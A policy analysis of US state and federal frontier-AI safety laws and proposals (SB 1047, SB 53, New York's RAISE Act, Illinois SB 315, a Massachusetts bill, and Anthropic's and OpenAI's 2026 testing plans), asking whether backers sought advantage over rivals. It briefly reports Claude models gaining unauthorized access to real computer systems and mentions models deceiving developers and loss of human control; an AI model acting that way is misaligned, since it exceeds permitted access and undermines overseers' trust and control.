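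The open-weight problem therefore explains the position of Meta and the investors well, but it does little to explain why OpenAI and Google objected. In its July letter, Anthropic described shared liability for misuse by others as the core of its proposal. Anthropic would have been liable too, but it could have managed this far more easily than developers of open-weight models because it can monitor how people use Claude. A free competitor might also have left the market. The proposal would have given Anthropic an advantage, although nothing in its letters shows that it wanted this result.

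### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models based on their cost and computation, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a small, specialized one might be just as dangerous and not be covered. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security.

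Newsom faulted SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, nearly the reverse of the complaint from startups and their investors, who feared that it would reach small developers. A law that met his objection could easily have covered more small companies than SB 1047 did. thezvi, a blogger who favored the bill, did not believe that this was Newsom's real objection and pointed to the heavy lobbying against the bill. Newsom turned for new proposals to a group led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill and whose own AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

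### Cost check

| | Developers that keep their weights private | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Any developer above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million for one model, probably starting with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | The same test, with a successor to Llama 3.1 the likeliest first case |
| What is the added cost? | Audits, fast incident reports and legal exposure; less for safety plans, which the leaders already had | The same, plus some responsibility for changes they cannot control |
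| How does it vary with size? | Audits and paperwork cost about the same for everyone covered, while maximum penalties rise with the cost of training | Legal risk is harder to justify for a model given away free |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | Developers below the threshold | Companies that sell access to private models, including Anthropic |

SB 1047 would have directly bound the leading developers but not most of the small ones. It would probably have burdened Meta most, and some of that burden would have passed to startups that relied on Meta's free models.

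## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois: turning voluntary practice into duty

On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they have published. It does not ban risky releases or require outside audits, nor does it require developers to be able to shut down their models. New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely modeled on it.

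Legislators wrote in the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers already publish such plans voluntarily, though not all of them report enough to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes much of the law as codifying what big companies already claim to do. A company that already did this work could therefore back such a law with little extra effort and burden competitors that had not, though the size of the burden depends on what the law demands and how far behind they were.

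### What SB 53 requires

California's law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Amodei cites the exemption for smaller developers in Anthropic's defense, but it is only partial. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold must still publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses, and must report serious incidents. It faces no civil fines under the law if it fails to do so, because the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) applies only to large developers.

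California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must explain how they decide which capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards they apply, how they protect their models' weights from theft, and how they handle models they use only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks. They can change the framework whenever they like, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

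When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or before, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish this in a system card, the document on a model's abilities and safety tests that several labs already release. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

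California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most of its categories require actual harm. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. SB 53 would not clearly require a report of such an incident unless it caused catastrophic harm or injury, or the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

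**Whistleblower protection.** The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law. A large developer must also provide these employees with an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own frameworks. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.0015% of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Kahn relayed for Anthropic. A developer of Anthropic's size would probably worry more about the publicity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and the committee's analysis lists the reduction among several changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits that would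 have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

SB 53 is much easier on open-weight developers than SB 1047 would have been. Publishing a model's weights counts as releasing it, so the developer must issue a report, but it isn't responsible for what others do with the model afterwards. It has to report incidents only once it discovers them.

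### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed its final, amended form on March 27, 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits the act with aligning with California's law instead of adding to a patchwork, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the two laws have the same scope. But New York gives developers less time to report incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must file an ownership statement with the department and pay a share of its administrative costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the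 NY Raise Act*.

Illinois went further than California and New York when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making it the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks and the law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the final act omitted it after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

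| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
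| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the Illinois fines and deadlines come from Forkast. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs through June 2026, instead gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days.

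The three laws have some support from people who are usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Which developers had to change

Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that California's threshold would in practice cover only those two companies. That count is probably too low, because many developers don't disclose how much computation they use. Anthropic has also published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it. About fifteen other models fell between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a few of their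 developers could exceed the threshold with their next model.

The table below compares what six developers were already doing when Newsom signed SB 53 with what the law added. It covers frameworks and model reports, the two duties outsiders can observe most easily.

| Developer | Practice by September 2025 | What SB 53 added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework since 2023; detailed system cards | Reports to the state, and fines for breaking its framework |
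| OpenAI | Framework and system cards | The same |
| Google | Framework and model cards, though the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks after the model | The same, and a deadline for each report |
| Meta | Framework since February 2025; model cards | The same, for any model above 10^26 FLOP |
| xAI | Framework completed in August 2025; Grok 4 launched that July without a safety report | The same, and a report with every new frontier model |
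| DeepSeek | Technical papers, but no comparable framework | Nothing while its models stay below 10^26 FLOP |

The lagging companies had therefore caught up on much of the paperwork before the law passed. Among the American developers, xAI probably had the most to change, but writing a report on Grok 4 costs far less than training it. DeepSeek had the most to add, but it was below the threshold.

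The companies differ more in how well they test their models than in whether they publish a framework. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites a tracker of companies' voluntary commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse. Advocacy groups assigned these grades, which measure more than SB 53 requires. If they are roughly right, a law that set a minimum standard of testing would have demanded much more of Anthropic's competitors than of Anthropic. SB 53 sets no such standard, so a company with a thin framework can comply by publishing it and following it.

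### Anthropic's proposal

Two months earlier, on July 7, 2025, Anthropic had asked for rules very close to SB 53. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and making it illegal to lie about compliance. It did not ask for audits. It suggested exempting smaller developers using cut-offs "on the order of" $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital, and invited startups to comment.

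The final law, SB 53, exempts more challengers from the full set of disclosures than Anthropic's suggested thresholds would have. A company with $300 million in revenue is below California's threshold but would have been above Anthropic's. Anthropic's version also had a spending test, so a new lab that spent $1 billion of its investors' money in a year with nothing on sale could have had to make the full disclosures. Under SB 53, it has to make only the shorter ones. Amodei can fairly say that Anthropic wanted an exemption for small companies, but legislators widened it in response to the bill's opponents.

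Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. It wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. This supports the skeptical view that Anthropic backed a law that would require it to change very little. But it also weakens the idea that the law was meant to hurt Anthropic's rivals, because by Anthropic's own account its closest competitors were already doing most of what the law required.

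Anthropic warned that without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models could "face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. It had made the same point in its July proposal about its own disclosures, which were voluntary and which a law would prevent it from withdrawing. On this reading, Anthropic accepted a small cost now in return for a guarantee that neither it nor its rivals could save money later by ending their disclosures. That guarantee is most valuable to the company that discloses most, but it also restricts that company.

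Anthropic also asked that developers disclose more detail about tests and safeguards, and that regulators be able to update the rules. It called the threshold of 10^26 FLOP acceptable but noted that some powerful models might fall below it. Lowering the threshold would cover more developers, and without the revenue exemption some of them would be the challengers that Anthropic says it wants to spare.

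### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). SB 53, which Anthropic had backed, had been in force since January 1 but did not prevent the change.

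One reason is that Anthropic had divided its promises between two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California can fine the company for breaking the compliance framework, but the pause pledge was in the voluntary policy.

Moving the pledge to the compliance framework would have made only a modest difference. Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company had written that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", which is accurate, but the law does allow a company to become less cautious openly. SB 53 would penalize a large developer that stopped publishing a framework, released a frontier model without a report, or ignored a rule still in its framework.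 Its ban on materially misleading statements about risk management might also apply to the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could hardly have kept advertising a pledge it no longer intended to honor.

The penalties may even discourage strong promises. A company can clearly violate a commitment to pause at a particular capability, but a commitment to "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to violate. Companies' lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep the compliance framework vague and put ambitious promises elsewhere. Anthropic said it kept two documents because its voluntary policy describes what best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law. That may be true, but the arrangement also leaves its boldest promises outside SB 53's requirement that a company do what it has written.

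### OpenAI comes around to state laws

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not back SB 53, but by the time Illinois voted on SB 315, it supported that bill, which included mandatory audits. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that both companies endorsed the bill, and that an OpenAI spokesperson praised its clear expectations on safety and incident reporting. The NYU center describes fierce lobbying against the bill by the rest of the technology industry.

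OpenAI calls its new position "reverse federalism", meaning that nearly identical state laws can add up to a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This is easier to square with its earlier preference for federal rules than it first appears, because California and New York had adopted matching rules. Once OpenAI had to write a framework for those two states, a third state that wanted the same framework added little except the audit. (A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace all three laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.)

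The audit is still a real concession. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it "a significant new obligation", and having already published a good framework does not exempt a large developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty does not begin until January 2028, which gives developers plenty of time to prepare and to lobby for a different rule. The auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, so a company that has promised little faces less risk from the audit.

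### Massachusetts and outside evaluation

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate tried to close that gap by passing an economic development bill that would require independent reviews of leading labs' frontier models at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, explains that the reviewers would judge a model's potential for catastrophe independently of the developer's guidelines. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. A separate yearly review, similar to the Illinois audit, would check compliance.

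Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in September that OpenAI and Google opposed it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI asked Massachusetts to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois and warned lawmakers in letters of "fragmented oversight". Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

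Fowler has a point about the cost. Every 120 days, reviewers testing a model for dangerous abilities would need access, computing power and the time of the company's own experts. OpenAI's other objection, that the reviews would slow the release of models useful for cybersecurity, is less convincing. The state couldn't block a release because of a bad review, and the review schedule doesn't by itself delay each new model. A company might still choose to delay a release if it feared bad publicity.

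Anthropic would bear these costs too, so its support can't be explained as an attempt to make others do what it already does. It might still expect to do better than its peers in the reviews. It was already planning an independent review, with the outside evaluation group METR, of its July incidents. Public findings would help whichever lab performed best, so a company that relies on its reputation for safety could reasonably see the reviews as good for business. But this would be a fairly risky way to gain an advantage, since the reviewers would be free to publish findings that embarrass Anthropic.

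The provision may never take effect. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the House version of the bill contains no AI rules. Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed as of early December 2026, and the bill will die if a common text does not pass by January 5. A common text would also need Governor Maura Healey's approval.

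### Cost check

There are no good public figures for the cost of complying with these laws, so the amounts below are relative. A large developer can use much the same framework in all three states, so the second and third laws add little cost.

| | Disclosure duties in the three states | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Those above both lines | Leading labs |
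| What is the added cost? | Little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; somewhat more for xAI | An auditor and staff time for every large developer | About three outside reviews a year, with public results |
| How does it vary with size? | Mostly fixed, so heaviest just above $500 million | The same | Partly fixed; testing probably costs more for a lab with many models |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | Labs that already disclose most, but only slightly | Developers below the revenue line | Labs used to outside testing, and developers the rule leaves out |

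The disclosure laws cost Anthropic and most of its rivals little. They mainly stop companies from cutting back on disclosure, and they leave companies considerable freedom, as the end of the pause pledge shows. The case that Anthropic used them to hold back competitors is weak. The Illinois audit and the Massachusetts evaluations would bind their backers more firmly, because a company can't satisfy either requirement with documents it has already published.

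## Mandatory testing before release: the 2026 proposals of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Massachusetts bill would let reviewers publish an alarming report on a model but not keep the model off the market. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken opposite positions on the power to block a release, when they published plans for federal testing eight days apart. OpenAI wanted a government body to examine the most capable models before release and recommend changes. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

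In an essay introducing Anthropic's plan, Amodei wrote that frontier models should face rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, airplanes and drugs do, and that the release of any model that fell short should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the plan would revive the accusation that Anthropic proposes strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Amodei's later essay on the subject again includes testing and auditing among its principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses that essay point by point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

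### What Anthropic proposed

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed regulating developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

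A developer would publish its results in a system card whenever it released a model materially more capable than its earlier ones, or one with materially weaker safeguards. Every six months it would also publish a risk report covering all the models it offers, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. It could remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but a reader should still be able to follow most of the reasoning.

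Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, get access to the most capable models, question the company, and publish a review stating any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic expected some companies to look for a lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

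Anthropic's proposal would also impose heavier security duties than the state laws do. California asks a large developer to describe how it protects its models' weights. Anthropic would require developers to protect their whole development environment from their own staff as well as outsiders, and to test that protection regularly with simulated attacks. Developers would tell the government what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them.

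Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, and gave legislators a menu instead of a single design. In the version it describes most fully, an agency would read the published documents and could act on any of four findings:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
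- the developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could limit this power by requiring the agency to go to court first, or by prohibiting it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

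This is milder than the licenses OpenAI and Microsoft proposed in 2023, because a developer that had tested its model and published its documents could release it without the agency's permission. Sacks's image of models queuing at "a DMV for AI" therefore doesn't fit the text very well, although it fits Amodei's essay better, in which he compared AI to products that do need approval. Anthropic also wrote that legislators "could begin with a lighter-touch model", so a country could adopt much of the framework and leave the blocking power for later.

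A shortage of evaluators could still cause delays. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but would give companies only six months to hire an evaluator. Anthropic already had a relationship with the evaluator METR. A developer that had just crossed the threshold would have to compete for the few qualified groups, and could face a ban on new releases if it found none. Anthropic also recommends government funding for evaluators, which would reduce this problem but probably not within six months.

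Fines would fall most heavily on the biggest companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that they rise with repeated violations and be "tied to global annual revenue". Anthropic named no percentage. At 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a company with Anthropic's reported revenue rate of $65 billion would pay $650 million, and one with $500 million in revenue would pay $5 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

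### Which companies the test would catch

The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of California's and would not exclude many serious developers by itself. A training run of that size cost about $10 million at 2024 prices, and chips have become more efficient since, so many venture-backed companies could afford one. Under Anthropic's test, such a company would stay exempt until it earned $500 million from AI or spent about $1 billion on research in a year.

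Developers often keep their training compute and research budgets secret, so some of the entries below are estimates.

| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Above either money limit? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Almost certainly | Yes, with a reported revenue rate of $65 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes; GPT-4.5 is estimated to exceed 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
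| Meta | Yes; Llama 3.1 used 3.8×10^25 | Yes, on research spending | Yes |
| xAI | Yes; Grok 3 and Grok 4 are estimated to exceed 10^26 | Almost certainly, on research spending | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | Probably | Apparently not in 2025 | Not until it grows |
| Cohere (Canada) | Unclear | Apparently not in 2025 | Not until it grows |
| Alibaba (China) | Probably, for its largest models | Almost certainly, on research spending | Probably |
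| DeepSeek (China) | Not its V3 model of 2024; later ones may be | Unclear | Unclear |

DeepSeek trained V3 with an estimated third of the computation needed to reach the threshold. The model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six FLOP per active parameter per token, puts its training computation at about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A successor trained with just over three times as much would cross the threshold, but DeepSeek would be covered only if it also met one of the money tests, and an American agency would struggle to check the accounts of a private Chinese company. Anthropic's list of duties also has no special provision for a developer without an American office.

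Today the money test probably exempts only a few companies. CSIS's public estimates implied that about eighteen models were above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026, and the richest labs had probably trained most of them. Mistral is the clearest example of a developer that would meet the compute threshold but be exempt under the money test. The exemption will matter more as computation gets cheaper.

If legislators keep the money test, it largely addresses Sacks's warning, made about a later bill, that a limit of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". But a large software or chip company that trains its own model could still qualify through its research spending, even if AI brings in little revenue. So could a new lab with rich investors and nothing on sale, the sort of challenger most likely to threaten the leaders. Anthropic has raised its suggested revenue limit since 2025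 but kept the spending test.

Anthropic's framework also leaves unclear whether a company that adapts someone else's large model must count the computation used to train the original. Nor can a challenger assume that its exemption will last. The agency would review the criteria every year, and Anthropic expects that legislators may want to replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A capability threshold would make sense for safety, since a small company's model could be just as useful to a terrorist as a large company's.

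### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, evaluate the most capable ones before their public release. These evaluations would become mandatory once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response to them.

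CAISI would also have to meet a legal deadline. If it ran out of staff, hardware or time, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this the crux of the design, because the rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. She thinks this could make the deadline hard to meet, mainly because CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for experts. She suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of letting the company release the model automatically.

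Khan accepts a respectable reason to deny the evaluator a veto, which is that a veto would put a single government censor between a company and the public. She finds the combination of publicity and legal liability workable for most risks. The combination is weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

The blueprint is closer to Altman's 2025 testimony against prior approval than to the licensing requirement he requested in 2023. OpenAI would accept scrutiny and possible embarrassment but keep control of its release dates.

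The deadline would help challengers too. If the law gave CAISI 30 days, the start-up in the earlier licensing example would spend at most $30 million while it waited, instead of $180 million, and could tell investors in advance when the wait would end. OpenAI's evaluation is therefore a much weaker barrier to competitors than the license.

The other costs are harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that federal rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", but it did not define the threshold at which they would apply. Khan calls the promised protection for small firms "asserted rather than engineered". In her view, the audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the top tier. Whether the cost is large enough to matter depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the testing.

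A start-up would face most of these costs at once. Besides the evaluation, large developers would need an annual outside audit, and those above certain capability levels would need periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. OpenAI already has much of this in place, because it publishes a safety framework and has worked with CAISI on tests before release. The start-up would have to build the same systems while preparing its first top-tier model, before earning anything from it.

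Even so, testing would cost little compared with a frontier training run, unless the threshold was low or certified assessors were scarce. Khan argues that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess by itself, perhaps faster than a new private industry could. If the government also paid, developers would bear almost none of the cost. OpenAI's preference for private assessors is therefore one of the choices that would cost a newcomer most, though it would also cost OpenAI money.

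### Altman's international certificate

Altman also proposed an international system in the Financial Times. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wants a forum led by the United States, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Access to frontier models and to markets would be the reward for complying. (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body in the same weeks.)

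The international plan could be a much higher barrier than the evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint. Under the blueprint, a company could ignore CAISI's advice and still sell its model. Under the international plan, a developer without a certificate might lose its foreign customers, and a country that refused to join might lose access to the best models. OpenAI would lose some sales in that country too, but a certified company would have less competition everywhere else, and the established American labs would probably be among the first to qualify. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

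Whether the plan would exclude anyone depends on the standards and on who may apply. It would be hard to call the plan protectionist if any developer could get a certificate by passing a published test. But if certification depended on a developer's home country, it would protect American labs from Chinese ones, no matter how safe the Chinese models were. Altman may well consider that a benefit, since the plan is meant to use access as leverage, rewarding countries that cooperate.

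### Cohere's objection

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made the broadest attack on the leading labs' proposals. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but accused a few dominant companies of acting as "a cartel by any other name". Part of his complaint was about a request to relax competition law, but neither testing plan depends on that change. His wider complaint was about who writes the standards, and The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) quoted his objection to leaving a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of safety.

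Gomez supported the charge with a case from finance. In 1975, he wrote, the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings, so it officially recognized three rating firms, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three recognized firms. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the firms later gave top grades to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

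The bond-rating example is a good warning about outside evaluators, whom AI developers might also choose and pay. Anthropic suggested several ways to avoid the same failure, including published standards for evaluators, pooled funding and random assignment. Khan raises a similar worry about OpenAI's auditors and recommends rotating them or having them selected independently. However, the rating system protected the rating firms from competition, not the companies whose bonds they rated, so the example supports Gomez's fear of poor oversight better than his claim that the rules would shut out other developers.

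Gomez's other example, from 1985, fits that claim more closely. European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law by arguing that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them. The leading AI labs would gain a comparable power if they wrote the tests their competitors had to pass. Neither company's plan formally gives them that power, though OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its methods with frontier developers.

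Cohere would probably not have to comply with Anthropic's rules at its 2025 size, while its largest American competitors would. But banks and governments might come to expect an independent evaluation from every supplier, including those the law exempts, and Cohere would then have to buy one or lose contracts.

Like Anthropic, Cohere has a commercial interest in the argument. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, reported a surge of interest in Cohere from potential customers. The next day Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, urged governments not to depend on a few central providers and said Cohere's customers can run its models on their own systems. A testing law that occasionally stopped an American model could bring Cohere more customers.

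### Meta's objection

Meta rejects any review before release. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an August 2026 essay that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". He proposed that companies give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, presents this as a more flexible alternative to letting the federal government screen models for up to a month.

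Zuckerberg did accept a non-government check on Meta's releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This delays Meta's releases very little and puts no obligation on anyone else.

Early access is sensible because officials could prepare for a dangerous capability before the public had it. It can't fully replace a test of the finished model, because a model may gain abilities late in training and developers add many of the safeguards near the end. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test those safeguards along with the model. The government could also start testing early and use the final weeks to check what had changed, which would shorten the delay Zuckerberg fears.

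In his argument about the American lead, he also treats a delayed release as delayed research. While reviewers examine one model, its developer can use it internally and train the next. A month's review of every model would therefore delay each release by a month, but the delays would not add up to a year after twelve models. The review would still slow the spread of AI to American businesses, and lost sales could leave less money for research. This might matter a great deal if the lead over China were only a month or two.

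Some critics objected to the essay for the opposite reason. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that governments urgently needed to bring about a pause in advanced AI development. He was objecting to Meta's pursuit of superintelligence more than to its claim about timing. A person could agree with Zuckerberg about the effect of a month's delay and still think the delay was justified.

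Meta had its own reasons to dislike delay. Fortune (2026) described it as trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta was also publishing the weights of some models again. Anthropic's menu of options would let an agency restrict a model already in use, but this would not work for a model whose weights had been published, so regulators would have to be stricter with such a model before its release.

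### Who loses most from a delay

The policy analyst Dean Ball explained that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball had an interest in the matter, since he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), but his reasoning applies to any company that sells access to its best model.

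A delay for testing costs the market leader the most money. At its reported revenue rate, Anthropic takes in about $5.4 billion a month. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, an illustrative figure, a month's delay would cost the company about $540 million. It could absorb this loss because its older models would keep selling. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public.

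A follower earns less each month than the leader, but a delay may take up a larger share of the time it has to sell a competitive model. Suppose the leader's new model stays ahead for six months, while a follower's is competitive for only two before the leaders release something better. If a regulator delays just one company's model by a month, the leader would lose a sixth of its best selling period, whereas the follower would lose half.

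When every covered company waits equally long, these periods start later but stay about the same length. How much the wait hurts a company then depends mostly on its cash. A start-up with $100 million in the bank that spends $30 million a month would use nearly a third of its money during a one-month delay. The same delay would hardly affect Meta, even though it is behind the leaders. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'*, Meta had already planned in 2025 to spend $72 billion on AI infrastructure.

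Anthropic's financial threshold would spare most start-ups this problem, but not a lab that spends over $1 billion a year on research and has no product. OpenAI's deadline would limit the wait for such a lab, whereas a ban under Anthropic's plan would last until the developer had corrected the violation. The leader can also have to wait, as Anthropic did in June when the government restricted its models without any such law. New inquiries to Cohere suggest that some of the leader's customers would look elsewhere, though the inquiries may not lead to sales.

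### Cost check

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Altman's international certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Developers of the "most capable" models, with no threshold given | Countries and companies, with no threshold given |
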